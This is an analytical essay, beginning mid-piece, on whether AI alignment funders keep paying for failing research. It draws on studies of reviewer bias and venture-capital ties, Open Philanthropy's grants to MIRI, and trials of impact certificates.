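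Green-Lowe's own account is the main source for the funders' replies. He sent a draft to five of them a week before publishing, and several people corrected details. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund anywhere has formal grantmaking criteria, and Green-Lowe replied with examples of foundations that publish theirs. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would do things just to earn points, such as arranging hundreds of meetings with unimportant congressional staff. A third had once favoured estimating how much each grant reduces the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too hard to get right.

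The funders did have some criteria. Open Philanthropy published a list for its AI governance grants, which included track record and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from -5 to +5 and required an average above a set threshold, but each manager decided what the scores meant. When Open Philanthropy rejected Green-Lowe's group, it gave reasons, including doubts about the group's political skills, but no scores.

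Green-Lowe is convincing about how informal the process was but much less so about the role of friendship. He doesn't count the grants that went to people whom officers knew, and his complaint is about which organisations get funded in the first place, not which ones keep their funding. His own case is some evidence against favouritism, because a Long-Term Future Fund manager had worked at the Center for AI Policy until February 2024 and the fund turned the group down the next month, although that manager may have stood aside.

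A rubric would probably also restrain favouritism less in alignment research than in housing, where two officers counting apartments should get the same number. Officers can honestly disagree when they rate the promise of a theoretical agenda out of five, so one who knows the researchers can award an extra point without lying.

### Informed and biased reviewers

Better evidence on closeness comes from the National Institutes of Health, the American government's main funder of medical research. Committees of working scientists judge its grant applications, and many of them know the applicants' work well. Li (2013) linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a draft of a study published in 2017. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

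Good scientists get cited more, so well-connected applicants might succeed more often simply because their work is better. The committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have less influence. To account for the difference in quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. To judge the quality of rejected applications too, she matched their titles to papers the applicants published anyway and counted the citations.

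Each additional permanent member who was close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But reviewers were also better at telling good work from bad in their own area. The correlation Li used to measure this was more than 50% higher for applicants close to at least one permanent member. In the draft, she estimated that ignoring these connections would lower the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), describes the benefits of expertise as only weakly outweighing the harm from bias.

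The result depends on citations being a fair measure of quality, and a close-knit group of researchers can cite one another for years while sharing the same mistake. Li also measured whether reviewers knew an applicant's work, not whether they liked the applicant. Personal ties have affected judgements even of finished work. Reviewers of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at the journal PLOS ONE were supposed to consider only scientific validity, but they rated authors about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer the authors were to them in the network of co-authors. A renewal is also partly a judgement of finished work, so the result is worrying for alignment funders, although the effect is small.

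Closeness doesn't always make reviewers kinder. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. Perhaps experts see more faults, and mark them down more readily when they feel no loyalty to the applicant.

Li's distinction between information and bias matters for escalation. In an invented example, 100 grants come up for renewal, of which 30 are sound and 70 have failed. An impartial outsider judges 70% of each group correctly and renews every grant that looks sound. An insider who knows the researchers judges 90% of each group correctly but sometimes can't bring themselves to refuse a grant they think has failed.

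| Who decides | Sound grants renewed | Failed grants renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 21 | 21 |
| Insider who always refuses when a grant looks failed | 27 | 7 |
| Insider who renews one in nine of those anyway | 27 | 14 |
| Insider who renews one in three of those anyway | 28 | 28 |

The insider in the third row knowingly renews seven failed grants, which is plainly escalation, while the outsider renews 21 by honest mistake. The outsider still wastes more money, so a funder that replaced this insider to prevent escalation would support more failed work. The insider renews more failed grants than the outsider only if they knowingly renew more than two in nine of the failures they recognise. Nobody knows what share real alignment grantmakers renew.

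Li also models what happens when a committee knows that a reviewer is partial. If the bias is small, the committee should still follow the reviewer's advice, because the extra information is worth having. If it is large, the committee can learn nothing from the reviewer's praise and should reject even applications that deserve funding. The committee can adjust for bias in this way only if it knows about the connection, which is a good argument for the internal disclosure that Coefficient Giving requires. This adjustment also gives a well-connected group some reason to want its officer to have a reputation for refusing friends.

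### Friendship among venture investors

Venture capital offers a test of whether market feedback stops close ties from harming investment decisions. *The Cost of Friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2012) uses the backgrounds of 3,510 venture capitalists who invested in 11,895 companies between 1975 and 2003. It compares each pair who invested together with pairs the lead investor could have formed but didn't. Two investors were 20.5% more likely to invest together if they had attended the same university, and 22.8% more likely if they belonged to the same ethnic minority.

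The chance of a successful exit was 18% lower when the partners had once worked for the same company, 22% lower when they had attended the same college as undergraduates, and 25% lower when they shared an ethnic minority background. Picking able partners improved the odds, which were higher when one of the pair had graduated from a top university and higher still when both had.

Gompers and colleagues found that little of the gap came from investors accepting weaker deals for the pleasure of working with friends. They think the most likely cause is poor decisions after investing. That is compatible with Buchner, Helbing and colleagues (2023), who found in data from 1985 to 2017 that investing with partners improved performance but repeatedly investing with the same partners harmed it.

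These investors had market feedback, which evidently doesn't prevent the harm such ties do. But neither study shows that the investors kept funding failing companies for too long. Poor decisions after investing could equally mean hiring the wrong chief executive. The ties were also between investors, not between investors and founders. The closest parallel in alignment funding is an officer and an approver with similar backgrounds, or two foundations whose staff trained together. A second foundation of that kind would be a weak substitute for an outside investor, even if it had its own money.

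*The cost of friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016), the published version of the study, found that the harm was greatest in early-stage investments. Young companies have few sales and short records, so this would fit the idea that ties matter most where other evidence is thin. The pattern could also arise because early investors tend to be more involved in running a company.

### When ties would keep a failing grant going

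Close ties can probably delay a decision to stop funding even when there is good evidence that the work is failing. Sympathy and politeness may have caused such a delay at the Irvine Foundation, but the evaluator could at least report low enrolment in its after-school programme, which no one could dismiss as a difference of opinion. An officer who funds a friend's theoretical agenda may never receive a report like that. The friend may be the only person who offers an explanation for slow progress, and the colleague who approves the renewal will hear that explanation from the officer.

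Close ties are more likely to prolong a failing grant when the evidence about the work is also weak. This is a judgement from neighbouring fields, since nobody has measured it for alignment grants. A funder could test it by comparing renewals where the officer had disclosed a tie with renewals where there was none. The funder would need to compare the groups' later work as well as their renewal rates, since officers may know some researchers because they are good. If officers renew their friends' grants on weaker evidence, those grants should turn out worse on average, unless the friends were better researchers to begin with.

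For theoretical work, the funder would have no later result to compare, so it would need judges who know neither side. For work on measurable failures, it could follow groups whose methods had clearly failed a test and see whether those with friends at the foundation kept their funding longer. If the groups with friends there lost funding as quickly as the others, clear evidence would seem enough to override the tie. Coefficient Giving already keeps the disclosure lists needed for this comparison. Outsiders can't make the comparison because the funder stopped publishing most of those relationships in 2017.

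## Have alignment funders kept paying for failing work?

The clearest sign of escalation in a grant record would be a funder renewing a grant after results that, by its own stated reasons, should have ended support. People disagree about what counts as progress in alignment research, so an outsider who applies a different standard may only show that they disagree with the funder.

Some payments resemble escalation but don't meet this test. A funder commits the last year of a three-year grant before it sees the results. It makes an exit grant after deciding to stop its support. A new grant may also fund different work, if the grantee has dropped what failed. Few alignment funders publish enough for an outsider to tell such payments from escalation.

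### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

Nuño Sempere's 2021 review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, covers 28 grants that the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. Each grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He rated the other 23, worth $803,650, mostly on what he could find in a brief search of Google and two online forums.

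| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven grants did at least as well as expected and six did worse. The other six, which received over a third of the money, had too little information online for Sempere to rate them. Between 26% and 52% of the grants were disappointing, depending on how those six turned out. Sempere followed up on some of the obscure projects and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so it would be wrong to count all six as failures.

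Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40% (by money, the top two rows come to 41%). He found this disappointing at first, then noted that it might be about right for a fund that backs projects that are unlikely to succeed. But a success rate, high or low, can't show whether the fund kept paying for failing work. Showing that would require knowing which of the disappointing grantees applied again, what the fund knew about their results by then, and whether it funded them again.

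Sempere shared his findings on each grant with some of the fund's managers but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot match his ratings to later grants. He worried that a negative public review would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and that it might be mistaken.

Sempere published two evaluations as examples. The first covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, though he couldn't tell whether the viewers included future researchers or donors. The second covered a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser said the grant kept the centre open until 2020, when it began to support itself. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected.

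Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better than the rest. If this is true more generally, funders have good reason to fund people with a track record again, and careful grantmaking would account for part of a high renewal rate.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a better test case because its main funder published its doubts and its conditions for renewing funding. MIRI was founded in 2000 and made technical research its main work in 2013. Its highly theoretical research agenda, Agent Foundations, dealt with questions such as how an AI system could reason reliably about its own computations.

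Before making its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work, and one programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly because one of the advisers, Paul Christiano, might have collaborated on older papers.

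The reviewers found most of the work unimpressive, though not trivial. Open Philanthropy summarised the advisers' view of the total output as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Despite what it called "strong reservations", Open Philanthropy gave $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years.

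Open Philanthropy had several reasons for giving anything at all. It wasn't confident in its own assessment, because few people were qualified to judge the work and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. It believed MIRI had helped bring attention to the alignment problem and would attract more researchers to the field. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

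MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews provided almost no evidence about its progress, because they were likely to be unfavorable either way. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI's staff and other researchers.

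But it did set conditions. It said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, and that it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To renew then, it would probably need to see at least one of three things: a case for the theory that was stronger and easier to evaluate, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. It also said it was unlikely to keep renewing two or three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

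| Date | Money for MIRI | What was known about its research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.5M from Open Philanthropy for one year | Reviewers mostly unimpressed |
| October 2017 | $3.75M from Open Philanthropy over three years | One very positive outside review, advisers still sceptical on balance |
| February 2019 | $2.65M from Open Philanthropy over two years | Open Philanthropy sees much the same pros and cons |
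| February 2020 | $7.7M from Open Philanthropy over two years | MIRI reports steady progress but disappointing concrete results |
| December 2020 | No new grant from Open Philanthropy | MIRI says its main research since 2017 has largely failed |
| May 2021 | $15.6M from an anonymous donor, $4.4M from Vitalik Buterin | MIRI is looking for a new plan |
| Early 2026 | $10M from Dustin Moskovitz, $2.9M from an anonymous donor | MIRI now works mainly on communications and policy |

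Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in 2017, before the planned reassessment, and raised it from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives as the main reason an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to logical statements that are too hard to check directly. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a more robust case that MIRI's research might prove extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

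This arguably met the first condition. When a funder is betting on a long shot, one enthusiastic expert can reasonably count for more than several unimpressed ones, because the bet succeeds only if the majority is wrong. But for almost any agenda, a funder that consults enough experts will probably find one who admires it. The review also covered work MIRI had already finished. During 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions, and the success of logical induction was weak evidence about whether those would succeed.

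The next two grants are harder to reconcile with the 2016 conditions. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that a committee's combined judgements determined the amount. The deeper reassessment was due at about this time, but the announcement doesn't mention one. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant, its largest to MIRI.

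MIRI had meanwhile become harder to evaluate because it kept most of its new research private, fearing that publishing might speed up the development of dangerous AI. In December 2019, two months before the largest grant, it reported both "steady progress" and disappointment at the concrete results so far, which Bowen would have called equivocal feedback.

MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy's funding would come to $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021, including the rest of its 2019 grant. That was about 60% of MIRI's expected budget and nearly three times the yearly amount Open Philanthropy had decided not to give in 2016.

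MIRI's other funders were not much of a check. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6.2 million of the $7.7 million. The rest was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency exchange co-founder who had agreed to support Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, but Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership and other funders covered his share. The Long-Term Future Fund added $100,000. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another nonprofit, gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected. It may have had doubts or a smaller budget, but MIRI gave no reason in its announcement.

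Of these grants, the one from 2020 comes closest to escalation. Open Philanthropy had said it would need a stronger case to keep renewing. It then approved a much larger sum for research that outsiders could no longer inspect, while describing the case as about the same.

There are also good reasons to doubt this was escalation. The 2020 announcement refers to earlier write-ups, including the one from 2017, which did claim a stronger case. The committee may have known more about the private research than the public did. Almost any active organisation could have met the third condition, a new benefit of some other kind. No one had yet called the research a failure.

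Self-justification doesn't explain the grant very well either. Open Philanthropy had published its doubts about MIRI from the beginning, so it had no early enthusiasm to defend. Ambiguous results and a willingness to back work that was unlikely to succeed fit the evidence better. Even if the 2019 and 2020 grants were both mistakes that Open Philanthropy should have recognised at the time, together they cost $10.4 million, about 3% of what Coefficient Giving committed to its AI portfolio in August 2026 alone.

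### Money after an admitted failure

MIRI was the first to declare the failure publicly, ten months after winning its largest grant from Open Philanthropy. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes its executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in the research to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory.

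MIRI gave up the work partly because Soares thought alignment researchers had to succeed before very advanced AI arrived, and that MIRI was moving too slowly to do so. No funder had set that deadline, but it affected MIRI's decision much as a shrinking bank balance affects a start-up's.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda. Soares was writing about different research, begun in 2017, so MIRI's announcement did not prove the reviewers right. MIRI says it continued to support both lines of research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

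A MIRI employee, speaking personally in a forum discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the Agent Foundations work a "slam dunk". They also called another ambitious research push "absolutely the right bet", even though it resulted in essentially nothing. They dated that push to 2020 and 2021, so it may have been the last stage of the work that Soares gave up on, or something slightly later. Research that produces nothing may still have been the right bet, but a donor without access to this research can't tell whether it was.

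MIRI received two large gifts five months after Soares's admission. Its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4 million from Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The gifts totaled about $20 million, compared with $14.6 million in general support from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020.

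These gifts fit the suspicion about alignment funders better than any of Open Philanthropy's grants do, at least in their timing. But the announcement doesn't give the donors' reasons. Both had supported MIRI before, and they may have been backing its staff rather than any particular research. MIRI has since noted that it tends to receive more from cryptocurrency donors in boom years, so the timing may reflect what the donors could afford more than what they thought of the research.

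The anonymous donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of the gift a year until 2024, with the rest available from 2025. The limit depended on the date, not on MIRI's results. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant also had a year left when Soares made his announcement, but this doesn't count as a renewal because Open Philanthropy had already committed the money.

Open Philanthropy appears to have made no further large general grants to MIRI after 2020. It may have stopped because the research had failed, or MIRI may never have asked for another grant, since it had enough money to go without a formal fundraiser from 2019 until 2025.

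MIRI spent at least $10.8 million in 2021 and 2022, judging by the range of yearly expenses in MIRI (2025). During that time it looked for a better plan, discussed AI risk with others in the field and continued some of its older research. In 2023 it turned to communications and policy to try to get governments to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than humans. It expected to end that year with $16 million in reserve, partly because a rising stock market had increased the value of its investments (MIRI, 2024).

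Because MIRI had large reserves, its funders did not have to decide whether to renew. A funder that pays several years in advance loses the renewal deadline that would otherwise make it review the grant. But secure funding may also have made it easier for MIRI to be honest, since Soares could admit failure in December 2020 without risking the next year's salaries.

By late 2025 MIRI needed donations again and didn't know how many past funders would support its new work. Its fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Returning donors gave 62% of the direct donations. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had paid for most of the 2020 grant.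 MIRI still does a little alignment research, but these donors were mainly paying for communications and policy, so Moskovitz wasn't paying to continue the earlier research, which had failed.

### Work that ended

Other alignment projects have ended too, though rarely because a funder published a finding of failure. Lightcone closed its offices for AI safety researchers in 2023 because it doubted whether the programme was doing good or harm. Like MIRI, Lightcone spoke publicly about the problems with its own work, and a funder that relies on grantees to do this needs them to be unusually candid.

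In the next case, funding decisions followed the donor's preferences. In 2024 Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it would leave a handful of areas that together received less than 5% of its annual grants. It also declined to enter some areas that staff wanted to explore, such as research on whether AI systems could have moral status. Good Ventures wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that its leaders believed in and had time for. Moskovitz said that every area he funds takes some of his energy, even when the sums are small, and that he finds this harder to justify when he isn't convinced of the work.

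Nobody said the grantees in those areas had performed badly, and Open Philanthropy apologised to them for the surprise. In October 2025 Good Ventures said it was willing to fund research on the moral status of AI systems after all. A living donor can evidently end funding that professional staff would have continued. That could help stop funders from backing failing work for too long if the donor were reacting to results, but here the donor was reacting to limited time and a lack of conviction.

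The Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's advocacy group, comes closest to being a case where funders withheld money because they doubted the work. It appealed to the public for money in 2025 after its institutional funding ran out, and closed when it couldn't raise enough. Funders had told the group that other organisations were more cost-effective. According to its staff, the funders couldn't or wouldn't say which results were cheaper elsewhere.

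So the funders did judge the group's performance, but outsiders can't check that judgement. The group could point to favourable press coverage, a newsletter with 1,400 subscribers and its own estimate of how much it had reduced the risk of catastrophe, but none of these shows that it changed a law. Funders can clearly refuse a group without a market price to guide them. They may not refuse a research group as readily, because a flaw in a theory is harder to see than an advocacy group's failure to win over politicians.

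A shortage of money can end good work too. Apart Research, which runs short research competitions and a programme for new AI safety researchers, also had to appeal to the public for funding in 2025. By its own account, it had done better than expected with its previous grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and the manager handling its new application rated it second among all their grants. The fund still turned it down, because the request was large and the fund was short of money. Apart advised other grantees to rely less on past results when predicting whether a funder will pay. Apart has an interest in presenting the decision this way, but if its account is accurate, the fund made the opposite mistake to escalation by ending support for work it thought was going well.

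### What outsiders cannot see

All these cases are public because someone chose to write about them. Open Philanthropy published its reservations about MIRI partly because other donors had also found MIRI hard to assess, and the Center for AI Policy and Apart spoke up because they needed money urgently. A group that loses a grant has good reason to keep quiet if it hopes to apply again, and a funder may keep quiet to protect the group, as Sempere did. So there are probably many more non-renewals than the published ones.

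Escalation may also be more common than it looks, since a funder can't report a failure it hasn't noticed. The public record leaves out both kinds of case, so nobody can tell whether it makes alignment funders look more lenient or more strict than they are.

The public record of grants may also be getting less complete. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used to list its grants in a public database. According to a comment in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a forum thread, it now features only selected grants on its individual funds' pages, and an independent database is the best substitute. A list of selected grants is of little use for finding escalation, because when a renewal is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the funder stopped supporting the work or chose not to feature the grant.

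The main closure in 2026 was that of a funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in August. Some of its former grantees will now apply to funders who had no part in choosing them. If the new funders reject many projects that the old managers would have renewed, that would be some evidence that the managers had become too attached to them, though the new funders may have different priorities.

Present evidence makes escalation plausible for one foundation grant, Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI, but does not prove it for any. The two gifts that followed MIRI's admission of failure came from individual donors, who had no published conditions to break. These cases are a very small sample, given that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025 alone.

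None of these cases shows a funder renewing a grant after a clear, agreed failure of the same work. That could mean that alignment funders stop when they see such a failure, or that they seldom see one. The MIRI case suggests that the second is at least part of the explanation, because Open Philanthropy had no obvious moment to stop over four years. Its reviewers were unimpressed, but MIRI had predicted that reaction whether or not the work was good. One expert was enthusiastic, and a report described steady progress with disappointing results.

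## Can alignment work be given real or artificial prices?

A group that sells something repeatedly faces the kind of event that was missing in the MIRI case, because its customers can leave. A funder of research that nobody buys can try to create such events by promising to pay for good results later and letting investors bet on which projects will produce them.

### Founding a company instead

In July 2026 the nonprofit funding platform Manifund published *Don't default to nonprofit*, which argues that people starting AI safety projects should ask who benefits from the work and whether any of those people can pay. If so, a company will usually learn faster than a charity. A charity hears from its donors when it raises money, every 3 to 12 months, and the donors have to reason at length about what might benefit people in the future. A customer only has to notice whether a product is useful,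 and the company sees the effect on its revenue within days. Feedback is slower still for alignment grants that run for two or three years.

Manifund also expects money for AI safety to grow a hundredfold and doubts that the number of trusted grantmakers can keep up. In his 2025 talk *How to spend 100x more on safety*, Manifund's head, Austin Chen, predicts that billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares will soon be available for the field. If Hazell's estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers is right, keeping pace with a hundredfold increase would mean finding 3,000 to 6,000. Customers and investors could instead make some of the decisions about which work to fund.

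Some groups already sell safety work. Manifund names Apollo Research, Goodfire and Gray Swan as examples of firms whose customers are AI companies or businesses that use AI models. Such firms sell tools for examining a model's internal workings, software that monitors AI agents, or tests of a system's security. Apollo began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit company because it wanted to grow.

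The invented research group could try the same thing. Suppose an AI company pays it $500,000 a year to use its method for reading a model's goals, then cancels after a year because the method fails on the newest model. The programme officer would then learn of a failure that three years of hopeful reports had not revealed. If the group became a company, it could also sell shares, and its backers would face down rounds and exits like other investors.

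Manifund has a stake in this advice because it and Lightcone run Surplus, an incubator for software start-ups. Surplus (2026) advertises $100,000 and a twelve-week programme in Berkeley.

### What customers pay for

Fast feedback helps alignment work only if it concerns safety. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes the charity founder Kat Woods's objection that customers usually want to improve their own lives right away. A company that listens to them may quickly get better at something that has little to do with safety.

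Much alignment research is also a public good: once it is published, people can use it whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a method costs $2 million to develop and would benefit the public by $50 million, but only five AI companies would buy it, for $100,000 each. It would earn only $500,000, so investors acting in their own interest would close the company developing it, and the public would lose the $50 million benefit. Manifund acknowledges this problem and lists research for publication among the activities that probably belong in a nonprofit.

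It makes another exception for watchdogs, which it says shouldn't take money from the AI companies they watch. Yet its first example of safety work that can pay for itself is selling services, including tests, to those same companies. Whether a paid tester can stay honest probably depends on why the customer wants the results. A developer looking for faults before a release has good reason to pay for a harsh test, but one that needs a favourable report to show a regulator has reason to hire a lenient tester.

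Investors can also pull a company away from its original purpose. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, worries in a comment quoted in the same post that founders can easily rationalise each step away from that purpose. Legal structures offer some protection. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, describes OpenAI's distinctive structure, in which a nonprofit controlled the business, investors and employees could earn only limited returns, and managers had to put safety before profit. In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to overhaul it. Many AI companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit, but Manifund concedes that the law does little to enforce this duty.

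Some of the revenue may come from philanthropy anyway. Surplus reminds founders that charities can buy from companies and invest in them, and several of the groups Manifund gives as examples charge other AI safety organisations for office space or training. If Coefficient Giving funds those customers, their spending shows what grantees find useful. But if the funder and its grantees share a mistaken view of what the field needs, spending based on that view will still look like healthy demand.

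Manifund's own income has a similar weakness. Manifund charges 5% on donations made through its site and would have to close if donors stopped using it, but the fee depends on how much people give, not on what the donations achieve.

Manifund replies to such objections that revenue is a "useful proxy" for doing good, not proof of it. For some work, this is right. If AI companies refuse a monitoring tool even when it is free, the tool isn't making their systems safer. Even then, it may be unclear why they refuse it. *Why AI safety should be for-profit* lists three possible explanations when nobody buys a product: people haven't heard of it, don't think it is worth the price, or don't want it at all. Only the last is a clear reason to stop working on it.

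In the forum discussion of *Don't default to nonprofit*, a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, speaking personally, disputed that companies are better at giving people credit for good work. The grantmaker thought high executive pay only shifts that judgement from grantmakers to a board, which has stronger incentives to pursue other goals. The grantmaker also thought the coming funding might make this the easiest time ever to found an ambitious nonprofit.

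Revenue is most informative about work that helps only if somebody uses it. A proof about how future AI systems might reason can be important even if nobody ever buys it, and a funder that wants a price for it would have to invent one.

### How an impact certificate works

An impact certificate is a tradable claim on the credit for a charitable project. An early backer pays for the project and receives the certificate, and a foundation may buy it later if the results are good, which is called retroactive funding. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander that also runs a grants programme, compares the foundation's role to that of a stock-market listing or a company that buys a start-up.

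Suppose a project needs $100,000 this year and another $100,000 next year. A foundation declines to fund it but promises to buy the certificate for $450,000 if the project works. An early backer pays for the first year. If the backer also pays for the second and the project works, the backer makes a profit of $250,000. If the project fails, the backer loses $200,000 and the foundation owes nothing.

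Suppose the first year goes badly and the backer lowers their estimate of the chance of success to 15%. A 15% chance of $450,000 is worth $67,500, less than the $100,000 it would cost to continue, so the backer should stop. An outsider who puts the chance at 30% would value it at $135,000. After setting aside $100,000 for the second year, the outsider could offer up to $35,000 for a certificate that cost the backer $100,000. The backer would record a loss whether they stopped or sold, but a grant officer in the same position would have no loss to record.

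The foundation still pays for failures indirectly, because nobody will back projects unless the successes cover the losses. Say a backer funds five such projects, correctly drops three after the first year and finishes the two that work. The backer spends $700,000 and receives $900,000 from the foundation. Funding all five projects to the end would have cost the foundation $1 million, while funding them directly and dropping the same three after the first year would have cost it $700,000. In this example, certificates save the foundation money only if it would have been slow to drop the failures itself.

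They also assume that the backer is quicker to stop than the foundation, which Guler's findings about venture capitalists give some reason to doubt.

### The 2023 trial

Astral Codex Ten tried this in 2023 with Manifold Markets, the prediction market company from which Manifund grew. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* invited any project that might improve knowledge of the future. The organisers promised to spend at least $20,000 on successful projects, and an anonymous donor's offer raised the maximum to $40,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Update*, the aim was to move the risk of failure from charitable foundations to investors.

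Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. After about six months, five judges estimated what each project was worth, and the organisers used the median as their starting offer. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* gives these figures for four of the projects:

| Project | Investors paid | Final offer to those investors |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality classes at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
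| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio, a tool that calculates how much to bet | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| A study of long-run forecasts | $3,000 | $2,000 |

At the judges' median values, only the Maryland classes made a profit for their investor. The organisers then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to about $31,000 and the number of profitable projects to three. In a market with many buyers, it would have taken a rival bid to raise the offers, but here the organisers were the only buyer and chose to pay more.

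The valuations were also rough. In *Austin's Scores*, Austin Chen, one of the judges, wrote that someone could persuade him to double or halve any of his figures. Halving the final offers would turn the gains on OPTIC and Manifolio into losses, and doubling the offer for the forecasting study would turn its loss into a gain. A median of five judges should be steadier than one judge's opinion, but only the Maryland classes had a result that an error of that size would not reverse. Even for those, Alexander distrusted his own rough calculation of $100,000, because such calculations make teaching look better than everything else.

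Chen noticed that the money a project had raised and the hours people had spent on it influenced how much he thought it was worth. This matters for escalation because, if later buyers do the same, a failing project can raise its price by spending more. Another judge tried to value only results, and so gave many projects nothing.

The investors' choices disappointed the organisers. The best-funded project received $8,000 to subsidise betting on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and the judges struggled to see why it was needed. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website that presents prediction markets in the style of a newspaper, because its founder wanted a valuation of $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000.

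Investors as a group got back less than they had put in. Chen objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of the Polymarket money, which made it a poor test of what outside investors would do. Excluding that money, he calculated that investors had spent about $26,000 on work worth $21,000 to $31,000. His comparison is a little too favourable, because it leaves out most of the Polymarket project's cost but still counts whatever value the judges gave the project.

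The hardest project to value was an unfinished attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Four judges gave it low values, while the fifth, Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, gave it $50,000 because he saw a 5% to 10% chance that it would prove worth more than $1 million. The median was $1,000. Alexander felt that the trial had failed this project, because certificates were supposed to free funders from predicting the future and the judges had ended up predicting it anyway.

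He offered its backers either $1,000 immediately or a later sale at whatever he then thought the project was worth, up to $10,000. The cap made waiting unattractive even to an optimist. For a backer who shared the fifth judge's view and expected nothing if the project fell short, waiting meant a 10% chance of $10,000, which is worth the same $1,000 as the immediate offer.

| Market event | Step that imitates it | What happened in the trial |
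|---|---|---|
| An outsider prices a new round | Investors bid for certificates | They rejected one founder's valuation of $20,000 |
| A later round sets a lower price | Holders resell their certificates | Holders did very little trading |
| The company runs out of money | Nobody will pay for more work | Some projects collapsed and their investors lost everything |
| A buyer takes over | A later funder buys the certificates | There was one main buyer with a fixed budget |
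| The venture fund ends | The later funder sets a date for valuations | The date came before some projects had finished |

Alexander rated the trial four out of ten and Chen rated it six. The trial made investors accept losses, which an ordinary grants round would not have done. But most investors paid once, at the start, so the trial could not show whether they would have stopped funding a failing project sooner than a foundation would.

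### Later trials

A second round in 2024 had five possible buyers, including two alignment funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Manifund (2024), they agreed to value a finished project as if it were a new application that was certain to succeed. This round was a more realistic test because each buyer could refuse a project that another wanted.

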